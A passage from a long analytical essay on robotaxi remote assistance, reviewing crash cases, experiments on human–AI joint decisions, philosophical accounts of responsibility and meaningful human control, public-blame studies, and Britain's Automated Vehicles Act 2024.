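Under the companies' description of remote assistance, the ADS had authority in all three cases. But the two Waymos began dangerous movements because of a person's input, while the Cruise began one without giving its remote staff a chance to object. Programming every car to rely more on people would have helped in the Cruise case in San Francisco, but would not have prevented the two Waymo cases. A rule requiring both the ADS and a person to agree before the car moved might have kept it still in each case.

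Waiting for a remote operator would have helped only if the operator had made the right decision. Koopman imagines that the Cruise robotaxi had waited, and that the operator had missed the signs that someone was underneath and told it to pull over. The woman would have suffered the same injuries. A second opinion after a crash is valuable only if the person giving it has a clear view around and beneath the car and knows to look there first.

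A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, was handled better. A child got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, then stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The child, who had minor injuries, had walked to the side of the road by herself.

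Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that comparison. The software braked, which no remote assistant could have done in time, and a person then decided when the car should move again. In the Cruise case, the software made both decisions.

Adding another person does not guarantee that someone will catch a mistake. In two of Tesla's crashes under remote driving, one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade, a safety monitor was also in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times, though other accounts put Tesla's early Austin monitors in the passenger seat. Either way, the monitor had a direct view of the street and did not stop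 a car moving at less than 10 mph. The monitor may not have had time, or may have assumed that the remote driver had seen the obstacle.

### When combinations gain and when they lose

Unlike the incidents, experiments can measure whether a human and a machine decide better together than either does alone, because researchers know the right answer to every question and can have each party answer separately. The broadest review of these experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which compared people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

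On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This loss is small, and would put an average combined result at about the 41st percentile of results for the better party alone. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A company can therefore truthfully say that its AI helps people decide, even when the AI would have done better without them.

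Combining people with AI brought gains when the people were better alone and losses when the AI was better, a pattern that matters for robotaxis and that the average does not show. In one experiment, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent and people 55, but together they scored only 69. People could have reached 73 by accepting every AI answer, so they must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

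Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when people chose between options, and significantly better results when they created something, such as a text. Judging whether a bus is signalling is a choice between options, so on its face the review counts against joint decisions in robotaxis, especially against asking people questions that the software answers better.

But in nearly all of these experiments, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Studies in which a formula makes the final decision, as it would under a weighted rule, have had better results. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues had neuroscience experts and language models predict the outcomes of studies. The experts were less accurate than the models, but adding their judgements, weighted by confidence, consistently improved on the models alone.

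Nikolas Zöller and colleagues report a similar result in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). They combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models across 2,133 written medical cases. The mixed groups beat single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The researchers attribute this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors.

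These newer results suggest that the earlier losses came partly from how people used the AI's advice, and not only from their having nothing to add. They are good evidence for combining judgements by formula when there is time to collect them, but weaker evidence for robotaxis, because the experts and doctors worked from written text and no one was waiting in traffic for their answer. Combining several doctors' judgements also averages out individual mistakes, whereas a robotaxi usually gets one answer from one assistant.

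### Trusting too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means following another party's judgement when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The people judging hotel reviews lost more by under-relying on the AI than they gained by correcting it. Automation complacency in a safety driver is a form of over-reliance.

A person and the software together can do worse than the better of the two alone if the person accepts the software's mistakes or overrules it when it is right. Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. If a company warns its remote assistants that the software makes mistakes, they will correct it more often, but they will also overrule it more often when it is right. To know whether the warning helped, the company would have to count both the corrections and the mistaken overrides.

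In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment with radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless someone could correct these errors, it would usually be best to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

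That conclusion supports a robotaxi that sorts questions by type and gives each to one party. For instance, the software alone would judge distances and gaps, while a person would interpret a police officer's gestures. This is simpler than weighing two answers to every question, and it avoids most of the losses reported in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. But when the chosen party is wrong, nobody checks its answer, as happened in Austin.

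In a robotaxi, the software can also rely too much or too little on a person. The Waymo in Austin relied too much on its remote assistant, and the Cruise in San Francisco relied too little on its staff. This difference from the experiments matters because a company can't easily change how much its assistants trust the software, but engineers can choose how much weight the software gives an answer once they know how reliable the answer is.

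The way a company asks its questions also affects the people who answer them. Motional's software sends its own plan along with the question. As long as the plans are good, an assistant who approves every plan without looking will give the same answers as one who checks each carefully. The company could tell them apart by occasionally sending a recorded scene with a bad plan when no real car is waiting for an answer. Koopman describes an extreme case of how this could go wrong, in which a chatbot tells a tired, badly trained operator that everything is fine and the operator, with a timer running, presses "proceed".

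### Sharing a steering wheel

Driving experiments test another kind of combination, in which a person and the automation steer together. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which continuous haptic control outperformed switching between manual driving and supervision, and also reduced distraction and workload. This supports sharing control rather than handing it back and forth, but it does not show whether sharing control works better than the automation alone.

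*Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), by Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer, compared three ways of steering a car round curves: the driver alone, the automation alone, and the driver with the automation adding its own forces to the wheel. The 42 participants, who varied in age and experience, drove in a stationary simulator. The researchers measured how far the car strayed from its intended path and how much the drivers moved the wheel.

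Compared with manual driving, shared control reduced the largest deviation by 11 per cent, and drivers reversed the direction of the wheel 16 per cent less often. The automation alone reduced the largest deviation by 35 per cent. The combination therefore did better than the person but worse than the machine, as in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The reason to keep a driver's hands on the wheel was that the automation might fail, but these curves contained nothing that it couldn't handle.

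*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) examined what happens when drivers lose automated steering guidance. In a simulator, 32 people each drove five times: once with no guidance, twice with guidance only after the car had drifted more than half a metre, and twice with continuous guidance, once at normal strength and once at double. Near the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

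All four kinds of guidance prevented large deviations, and continuous guidance kept the cars closest to the centre of the lane. But participants steered worse for a short time after continuous guidance stopped, which did not happen with guidance that acted only on large errors. This suggests that a safety driver can come to depend on constant help within a single drive, and that helping her only when needed preserves her skill. The effect on her could be larger in a robotaxi, which does nearly all the steering, but the experiment is too short to show that.

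#### How far this applies to a remote assistant

A safety driver is fairly similar to the people in these experiments, because she can correct the steering many times a second. A remote driver is also similar, except that she works with a delay and cannot feel the car.

A remote assistant usually answers one question about a stopped car. The finding that shared steering reduces drift in a curve is almost no help in judging whether an assistant can recognise a bus's signals on a screen. Experiments in which people and software label the same pictures are closer to this job, although their participants usually have no queue of waiting cars and no manager timing them. Resolving the dispute requires testing trained remote assistants on real requests from robotaxis, which no experiment described here does.

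### The figures nobody has published

The public learns about remote assistance mainly when it fails. A bus camera recorded the Austin mistake, and the red-light case drew attention after a moped rider fell. When an assistant correctly tells a car that an object in the road is an empty bag, the car drives on and nobody outside the company hears about it. Some failures also go unnoticed by the public, such as a wrong answer that keeps a car waiting for a minute at an inactive bus.

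The error rate of remote staff is unknown because all seven companies withheld how often their staff intervene. Even if it were known, whether to ask them would also depend on how often the software would have been wrong. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, asking her reduces errors when the software would have been wrong twice in 100, but increases them when it would have been wrong once in 1,000.

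Suppose a company reviewed 10,000 questions about whether a bus was signalling. The numbers are invented, and all mistakes count equally to keep the example simple. The software's best guess was wrong 200 times, and the assistants' answers were wrong 100 times. Both were wrong on 40 of the questions.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 9,740 | 60 |
| Software wrong | 160 | 40 |

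If the car always follows the assistant, it makes 100 mistakes. A weighted rule can't correct the 40 cases in which the car and the assistant are both wrong, so it can reduce mistakes only in the 220 cases where they disagree. The assistant is right in 160 of these, or about 73 per cent, so the rule has to pick the right party more often than that to do better than the assistant alone. If it picked correctly in 90 per cent of disagreements, the car would make 62 mistakes instead of 100.

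Now suppose that all 100 of the assistants' mistakes fell in scenes where the software was also wrong. The assistants would then be right in every disagreement, and no rule could improve on following them. The two examples have the same error rates for each party and differ only in how much their mistakes overlap, so a company that published the rates without the overlap would not show whether the two together decide better than either alone.

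To settle the dispute, a company would have to record four things for each request: what the software would have done without an answer, what the assistant answered, what the car did, and what was really there. Reviewers who had not seen the software's choice or the assistant's answer could establish what was there from the recordings. For accountability, Koopman wants states to make companies keep auditable logs of who took part in each remote interaction. The same logs could also hold these four records.

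The figures also need to cover scenes where the car did not request help, because a record of requests would omit every closed lane the software failed to recognise. A random sample of ordinary driving, with extra footage of roadworks, school buses and emergency scenes, would show how often a person watching would have objected. For safety drivers, the equivalent is to compare the number of takeovers that prevented a crash with the number that were unnecessary or caused one.

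Companies may reasonably want to keep individual recordings private, because they show passengers and people in the street, but counts like those in the table reveal much less. If a company's software rejects bad advice as reliably as the company told Senator Markey, the company could prove it with the 60 cases in which only the assistant was wrong.

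## Who is morally responsible when control is divided

Even if a weighted rule made fewer mistakes than the software or the remote staff alone, some of its decisions would still injure people. Someone would then have to explain what happened, compensate the victim and fix the system. Dividing control can make it hard to tell who that should be.

### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone for a harm. She must have known, or been able to find out, that her conduct could cause it. She must have had some control over the outcome. She must also have had a fair chance to act differently. She lacks that chance if she has only half a second to respond, or if her employer gives her too little time to look.

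In the example of the street with the cones, the car stops, a remote assistant approves a path over the centre line, and the car takes it and injures an oncoming cyclist. The table applies the conditions to everyone involved, including a safety driver if the car has one.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Fair chance to act differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Knew that the software sometimes misses cyclists, but knew nothing of this street | Could change the software months earlier | Yes, if she had the time and authority to fix the fault or hold back the release |
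| Safety driver | Could see the cyclist if she was watching | Could brake or steer | Only if she had time to react and a shift that let her stay alert |
| Remote assistant | Saw only what the cameras showed | Could refuse the path, but could not brake | Only if the picture was clear and she had time to study it |
| Passenger | Knew only that robotaxis sometimes crash | Could ask the car to pull over | Hardly ever |
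| Company | Had records from the whole fleet and could run tests | Chose the streets, the software, the staffing and the wording of the question | Yes, over months or years |

The company meets the conditions for moral responsibility most easily. But a company decides through people, so their individual responsibility should be considered too. Those who approved the software release or set the number of assistants on duty may deserve blame, while an engineer who reported the fault and was ignored by her manager does not.

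A safety driver's moral responsibility depends on how well a person can do the job. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) accept a duty to watch the road and intervene for as long as doing so prevents accidents. They argue that once people typically can't intervene in time, blaming someone for failing to do so is a form of defamation, and is worse when the state does it. They cite German figures of about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres of driving. A safety driver who covers 60 miles a shift would wait about 15,000 shifts, or more than 60 working years, for an event that rare.

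Passengers are harder to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject the view that a passenger whose car hits a cyclist is to blame for taking a risk that turned out badly, because every other passenger takes the same risk and she was simply unlucky. The same reasoning applies to some extent to remote assistants. If ten of them approve similar paths after equally careless looks and only one car hits a cyclist, the assistant who approved that car's path was no more careless than the other nine.

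### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there will be harms for which nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. Andreas Matthias named this the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that we can fairly hold a person responsible for a machine only if she can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. We can't then fairly hold either of them responsible for the result, and we can't hold the machine responsible either.

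Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they caused. The programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and the commander who sends it out doesn't control which target it picks. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. If his argument carries over to cars, it counts against giving any robotaxi the final say, however few people it injures.

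The weak point in Matthias's argument is how much a person has to predict to be responsible. We can blame a builder who leaves a trench uncovered because he knows someone might fall in, even if he doesn't know who. Similarly, nobody at a robotaxi company can predict what one car will do on a given morning, but its engineers can predict that a new software release might change how the cars behave around school buses, and they can test for it. The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. It is weaker for a fleet updated in numbered releases, because the company can examine each release before installing it.

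That narrows the gap but does not close it. A company might test carefully and meet every public standard, and its car might still kill a pedestrian because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody would then deserve blame, just as nobody does when a careful human driver hits a child who runs out in front of the car.

But responsibility involves more than guilt. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps in responsibility. One is in culpability, and two are in accountability, where people can't explain a system's behaviour to those affected or officials can't explain it to the public. The fourth is in *active responsibility*, where people can't meet their duty to prevent harm. After an unforeseeable crash, there may be no one to blame, but an engineer can still explain the fault and correct it in every car.

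### Who could fill the gap

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would spread responsibility over everyone who uses automated cars. They argue that users take part in a practice that endangers others, so they should share its costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, even though they did nothing blameworthy. For robotaxis, this could be a charge on each fare. If a fleet caused 10 million dollars of harm over 100 million trips, the charge would be 10 cents.

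This pays the injured reliably without finding a culprit. It does much less for accountability, because a passenger who pays 10 cents can't explain the software or repair it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would also leave manufacturers some responsibility, partly as an incentive to keep improving the cars, but not so much that they stop developing a technology that saves lives.

Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), where a person of high rank would accept responsibility for whatever the robot does. A robotaxi company could have a named executive sign for each release. Her signature would make it fair to demand an explanation, and perhaps her resignation, but it couldn't make her guilty of something she had no way to foresee. It would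 also be worth little if she had no power to stop the release, since the company would then just be paying her to take the blame.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm questions whether an automated car acts alone. He grants that it has a limited kind of agency, since it pursues goals and adjusts to its surroundings, but people gave it those goals, and the people who supervise it can stop it or change how it works. He compares this to a partnership in which one side is in charge. To find who is responsible, we should ask who supervises the car and who can update it, rather than who was steering.

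On this view, the company is responsible for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. This is the best of these replies because it directs attention to the people who can prevent the next crash. But it works only if someone actually supervises the car. An assistant who sees a car for 20 seconds and never learns what it did next lacks the knowledge and time to be fairly blamed, even if she is called its supervisor.

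### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to design systems so that the gap doesn't arise. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people, not computers, to keep control of the use of force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the idea a philosophical basis and the two conditions already mentioned, tracking and tracing.

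Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from *guidance control*, an idea in the debate about free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons, so that she would have acted differently given a good enough reason. They apply this idea to a whole system of people and machines.

An engineer can then test tracking by switching a school bus's signals on and off and checking whether the car's behaviour changes with them. In Austin, the car's behaviour tracked the signals until the agent's answer arrived. Tracing requires a person who understands the system and answers for it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that person to be anyone in the chain of design and operation.

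Researchers at Delft University of Technology have applied the idea of meaningful human control to driving. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale that orders people by how close they are to the car's behaviour. A driver who wants to brake is near, while designers, regulators and society are further away. On this account, all of them can exercise control, for example when a regulator bans a manoeuvre, so a car can be under meaningful human control with nobody inside it.

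The Delft group also has a scoring method, in which assessors give each person a mark from 0 to 5 on four points: operational control, involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of their moral responsibility for it. The method takes the highest mark on each point, and the lowest of these four is the final score. When the group tried it on a car that either a human or the software could drive, control and involvement scored well but both kinds of understanding got 2, so the final score was 2.

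Taking the lowest mark is sensible, since good brakes don't make up for a driver who misunderstands the car. Taking the highest mark on each point is riskier, because the marks can come from different people. If a safety driver scores 5 for control and 1 for understanding, and an engineer in an office scores 1 for control and 5 for understanding, the method records 5 for both, even though neither person could both understand the danger and act on it.

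The theory also leaves open whose reasons a car should track when they conflict. For example, a late passenger may want the car to squeeze past a cyclist who wants it to wait.

#### Testing the arrangements

A car with the final say can track reasons that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect, such as a cyclist in its path. It tracks reasons poorly when it can't recognise the situation, such as a closed freeway lane. It can meet the tracing condition if people at the company understand how the software behaves in traffic and accept responsibility for it. A company doesn't meet that condition just by stating that the ADS is responsible.

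An attentive safety driver improves tracking, because she can act on reasons the software misses. She can also satisfy tracing if she is trained and knows what the job demands. Both depend on her attention, which fades as the car gets better. In a workshop reported in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), 11 experts thought that people who supervise partly automated cars often lack meaningful control, and warned that naming someone as liable doesn't show who is really responsible.

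A car with a remote assistant tracks her reasons only if they fit the question she is given. If she sees children gathering behind a bus but can only answer a question about the lights, she may have no way to report them. The tracing condition is also only weakly met if she doesn't know what the car will do with her answer. A remote driver comes closer to meeting it because she knows the car will go where she steers.

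Weighted co-decision could track best, since it responds to what both the human and the software detect. It is also the hardest arrangement to trace, because someone has to understand how the weights combined two judgements into one movement and accept responsibility for them.

Giving a person a button may satisfy neither condition. For example, a safety monitor in the passenger seat may only be able to stop the car. If a lorry is closing fast from behind, she wants the car to move over, and stopping would make things worse, so the car can't respond to her reason. If the company also never told her which hazards the software tends to miss, she doesn't understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition. The car then isn't under her meaningful control, even though she is on board and the company's records list her as the person overseeing it.

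Users' sense of control is a poor guide to who is responsible. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed what 99 Tesla users said about their cars' driving. They found 26 cases in which someone felt safe about the braking, but in 7 of them the car had not braked as the person wanted. Some felt safe because they were ready to take over, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

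### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argued, public accounts stressed the operators' errors and gave too little weight to how the system had confused them.

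Safety drivers and remote assistants both face this risk. They come last in the chain of decisions, and investigators can name them within hours. The people who wrote the prompt or lengthened the shifts made their choices months earlier, usually in a group.

Not every operator who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. The Uber safety driver in Tempe had a real chance to avoid the crash but was looking away, so she deserved some blame. The concept applies to where the rest of the blame went. One test is to imagine other people with the same training, shift and equipment. If many of them would also have failed, the main fault lies in the job. Uber had often caught safety drivers breaking its phone policy, which suggests that much of the fault lay in the job.

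### When a driving decision counts as advice

Calling a remote worker's decision "advice" could mean that nobody is held responsible for a death. Koopman imagines a robotaxi in Oklahoma, where the law makes the automated driving system (ADS) responsible for obeying the rules of the road. A remote assistant in Central America wrongly tells it to proceed, and it kills a pedestrian. The assistant isn't responsible because she only gave advice. Responsibility falls on the ADS, but nobody can punish a computer. A human driver who made the same choice could be guilty of negligence.

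In Koopman's view, this arrangement also rewards companies for lowering their standards. If advice does not affect safety, a company has little reason to pay for skilled staff or reliable equipment. Careful companies would then face pressure from cheaper competitors.

Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer of the ADS accountable for any negligent driving while the system is engaged. If an assistant gives bad advice, the ADS is at fault for accepting it. He strongly recommends against making assistants answer for their advice, because he expects companies to use them as a moral crumple zone. He still wants the law to apply to assistants who are reckless, and he doesn't want companies to escape responsibility by hiring assistants through contractors.

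The companies' best reply is that their position already assigns responsibility correctly. If the ADS a company built makes the decision, the company is responsible for it. The company isn't shifting blame to the assistant, who has no authority over the decision. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay adds that an assistant might let the car relax its ordinary driving rules while its collision avoidance stays on, so she never decides whether it hits someone.

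If the company means this reply, it is a good one and leaves little to dispute with Koopman. Such a company would say publicly, before any crash, that it treats a wrong answer from its staff as its own driving error, and it wouldn't use the assistant's mistake as an excuse. The point about collision avoidance is less convincing when the car is near a school bus, because the bus can hide a child from the sensors. A company that accepts responsibility in general can still make one employee bear all the consequences, so outsiders would also need to know what happened to her and to the people who designed her job.

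### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested how the public divides blame between people and machines. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to watch and step in, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

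In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into a pedestrian. Participants overwhelmingly blamed the second driver, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine.

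| Study | Participants who read about shared cars | Type of story | Extra blame on the human when both erred, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, online | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382, online | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389, online | The car must hit either one person or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375, online | Imitation news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, matched to the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 points |

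(In the first three studies the figure combines ratings of blame and of causing the death.)

Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, the machine's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when a human supervised it, and 48.5 when it supervised a human.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when both drivers err, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies. The last two studies used the same method, but the extra blame fell from 10.7 points on a 100-point scale to 2.6 when the participants resembled the American public. Such a small gap is weak support for a claim about juries.

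None of the stories involved a remote assistant. The Austin case most resembles the stories in which a mistaken second driver overrules a correct main driver, so the experiments suggest that people would mainly blame the agent. But the agent only answered a question, and people might judge that differently from grabbing the wheel.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether people blame a driver less when the driver could do little to prevent the crash. Each of the 250 participants read one of five stories in which a car drives itself for a long time, suddenly asks the driver to take over, and crashes. Depending on the story, the driver is paying attention, distracted by the car's screen, or daydreaming.

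Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over, but still blamed them. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered no less than drivers who had chosen to read the news. In the model, estimated responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver.

Even passengers with no control get some blame. An earlier version of the work by Awad and colleagues, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), suggests that people see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting in. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a similar finding that participants expected the occupants of fully automated cars to foresee possible harm.

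When people can't blame the machine, they may shift some of that blame to the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases about generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that the AI could not legally bear fault, the jurors divided it again. Where they had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the calculation. Nobody has shown that this happens with robotaxis, where the pedestrian would correspond to the victim and the passenger to the user.

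#### Blame and desert

These experiments show whom people blame, not who deserves blame. Most people can be wrong about a safety driver, and the work by Beckers and colleagues suggests they sometimes are. Participants accepted that the driver had little ability to prevent the crash, yet they didn't blame him less for it. One defense of their judgment is that the driver was at fault earlier, when he let himself get distracted. That works for the driver who chose to read the news, but much less well for the one whose mind wandered, as most people's would.

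Short stories also leave out facts that matter. A reader who learns only that a car and its driver both failed to brake can't consider whether the company had delayed the braking on purpose, as Uber did.

If, as these results suggest, the public tends to blame the person closest to the crash, a company can expect to benefit from employing that person even when she adds little safety. Investigators should therefore examine the design of her job before they interview her about her mistake.

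### Whether weights can divide blame

A weighted rule seems to let us divide blame exactly. If the human's judgement had a weight of 0.3, perhaps she should take 30 per cent of the blame.

In the earlier example, a driver with a steering weight of 0.3 turns the wheel 10 degrees to avoid an obstacle, but the car turns only 3 degrees because the software has the other 0.7. If the obstacle is a road worker and the car hits him, the driver deserves no blame, because she did exactly what she should have done. Whoever set her weight at 0.3 decided in advance that her steering would not be enough. The weights don't account for that decision, even though they add up to 1.

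Weights don't reliably measure influence. Suppose a car proceeds when those approving hold more than half of the total weight. If the software has 0.7 and the assistant 0.3, her answer never affects the outcome. If the software has 0.49, the assistant 0.48 and a second program 0.03, any two of them can release the car but none can do so alone. The program with 0.03 therefore has as much power as either of the others.

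Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a better measure of influence in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count how many other things would have had to change for one party's choice to decide the outcome. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1 / (1 + k). Suppose a car may move only if both the software and the assistant approve, and both wrongly do. Either could have stopped it alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If one approval is enough and both approve, k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, which fits how people usually think about blame, since they don't consider someone who could have prevented a death half as guilty because a second person could have prevented it too.

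Degrees of this kind measure causal influence rather than fault, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she knew. An assistant who knows that her answer changes the car's decision once in 20 requests would have a degree of blame of 0.05, which seems far too low if she answered without looking. This definition would also let a company reduce everyone's blame by adding more parties to the rule.

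It is better to judge each party by what it was supposed to do. The assistant is responsible for looking carefully and reporting honestly, and the engineers are responsible for software that interprets the scene as accurately as they claimed. The people who set the weights are responsible for the error rates they relied on, for how much worse they considered a crash than a delay, and for telling the assistant how much her answer would count. If the software adjusts the weights while the car drives, whoever chose the adjustment method is responsible for that choice, even though no person set the weight to 0.3 at that moment.

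Investigators can only do this if the company's logs of remote requests also record the weights at the time and who approved the method. The logs must also show what the car would have done if either judgement had been different, or investigators can't tell whether the assistant's mistake changed what the car did.

Financial compensation is easier to divide than moral responsibility, but the weights used in a joint decision would be a bad basis for dividing it. An injured cyclist shouldn't receive less because part of the weight belonged to a remote assistant who can't pay.

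### People who never chose the arrangement

Pedestrians bear risk under every arrangement without having chosen any of them. The passenger chose the ride, the safety driver chose the job, and the company earns money from the ride and the driver's work.

The usual answer is that pedestrians also benefit if robotaxis crash less than human drivers do, but the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that this overlooks who dies. If automated cars halved 32,000 annual road deaths, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Those 4,000 could object that society sacrificed them to save other people.

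Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that we should look at everyone's risk beforehand, not at who dies in the end. A seat belt occasionally kills someone who would have survived without it, but wearing it was still in that person's interest when he put it on. The reply is sound only if no identifiable group faces a higher risk than before, a condition they state themselves.

Pedestrians are such a group, so a fall in total deaths isn't enough. If robotaxis cut a city's yearly deaths in cars from 80 to 40 but raised deaths on foot from 20 to 25, total deaths would fall from 100 to 65, but pedestrians would be worse off for the benefit of people in cars. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view of emergencies, stating that those who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties" (quoted in Awad et al.).

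Pedestrians can therefore ask companies to publish the risk to them separately from the risk to passengers, and to break it down further for children, older people and wheelchair users, whom software may detect less well. This applies whoever controls the car, since a safety driver or a weighted rule could also protect passengers better than pedestrians.

Someone injured by a robotaxi deserves an explanation. She has no contract with the company and no access to its records, so she shouldn't have to work out whether the mistake came from the software, a remote assistant or a badly chosen weight in the joint decision before anyone will explain the crash to her. Because the company put the car on the road, it should explain the crash first and divide responsibility among its own people and suppliers afterwards.

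## How the law assigns control and liability

In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a driverless taxi that a school bus wasn't signalling, and the taxi drove past it. Police may want to fine someone in a case like this. If the taxi hits a child, her family will want compensation, and prosecutors may consider charges. Different people can be liable for the fine, the compensation and the criminal charges, and countries disagree about who they are.

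### Britain: the companies answer

Britain's main law, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), requires every authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally. This will usually be the manufacturer or developer, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's summary. The Act also lets ministers license operators for journeys with no *user-in-charge*, meaning nobody on board who could take control. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip.

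If a British robotaxi passed a school bus because remote staff gave it bad advice, the self-driving entity would be responsible for how the car drove, and the operator for how its staff responded. One company could hold both roles. If two companies split them, each could blame the other, since the self-driving entity might have written the prompt and the operator might have trained the person who answered it.

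The regulator wouldn't have to wait for them to settle this. Once an authorised car has committed a traffic infraction, the transport secretary may suspend or withdraw its authorisation, whoever caused the mistake. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so one wrong answer could in theory take a whole fleet off the road. (The Act doesn't demand perfection. A car can pass the self-driving test if its risk of breaking traffic rules is "acceptably low".)

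The UK Parliament gave the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. This immunity matters for private cars with a steering wheel, but it doesn't cover a remote assistant, because a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle. The assistant may not need immunity, since most driving offences apply only to drivers, but a court could have to decide whether her response to the car amounted to driving.

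To find out what happened, Britain's investigators could require a company to produce anyone who does or did paid work for it, even someone with no other connection to the UK, such as a remote assistant in Manila. Prosecutors generally couldn't use the assistant's answers against her, except when prosecuting offences such as giving false information, so she would have less reason to hide that she was rushed or that the prompt confused her.

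A company that withheld safety information the regulator had required would commit a crime, and anyone who destroyed or altered such information to mislead the regulator could go to prison for up to five years. When the American companies declined to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene, he had no such power to require an answer under threat of prosecution.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays that person and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

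Most of this is still a plan. The parts of the 2024 Act on authorisation and licensing did not take effect when Parliament passed it. Carrilho's September 2026 summary for the website Net Zero Compare gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. The government has also planned a separate permit scheme so that pilot taxi services can start earlier.

### Germany: a person approves the manoeuvre

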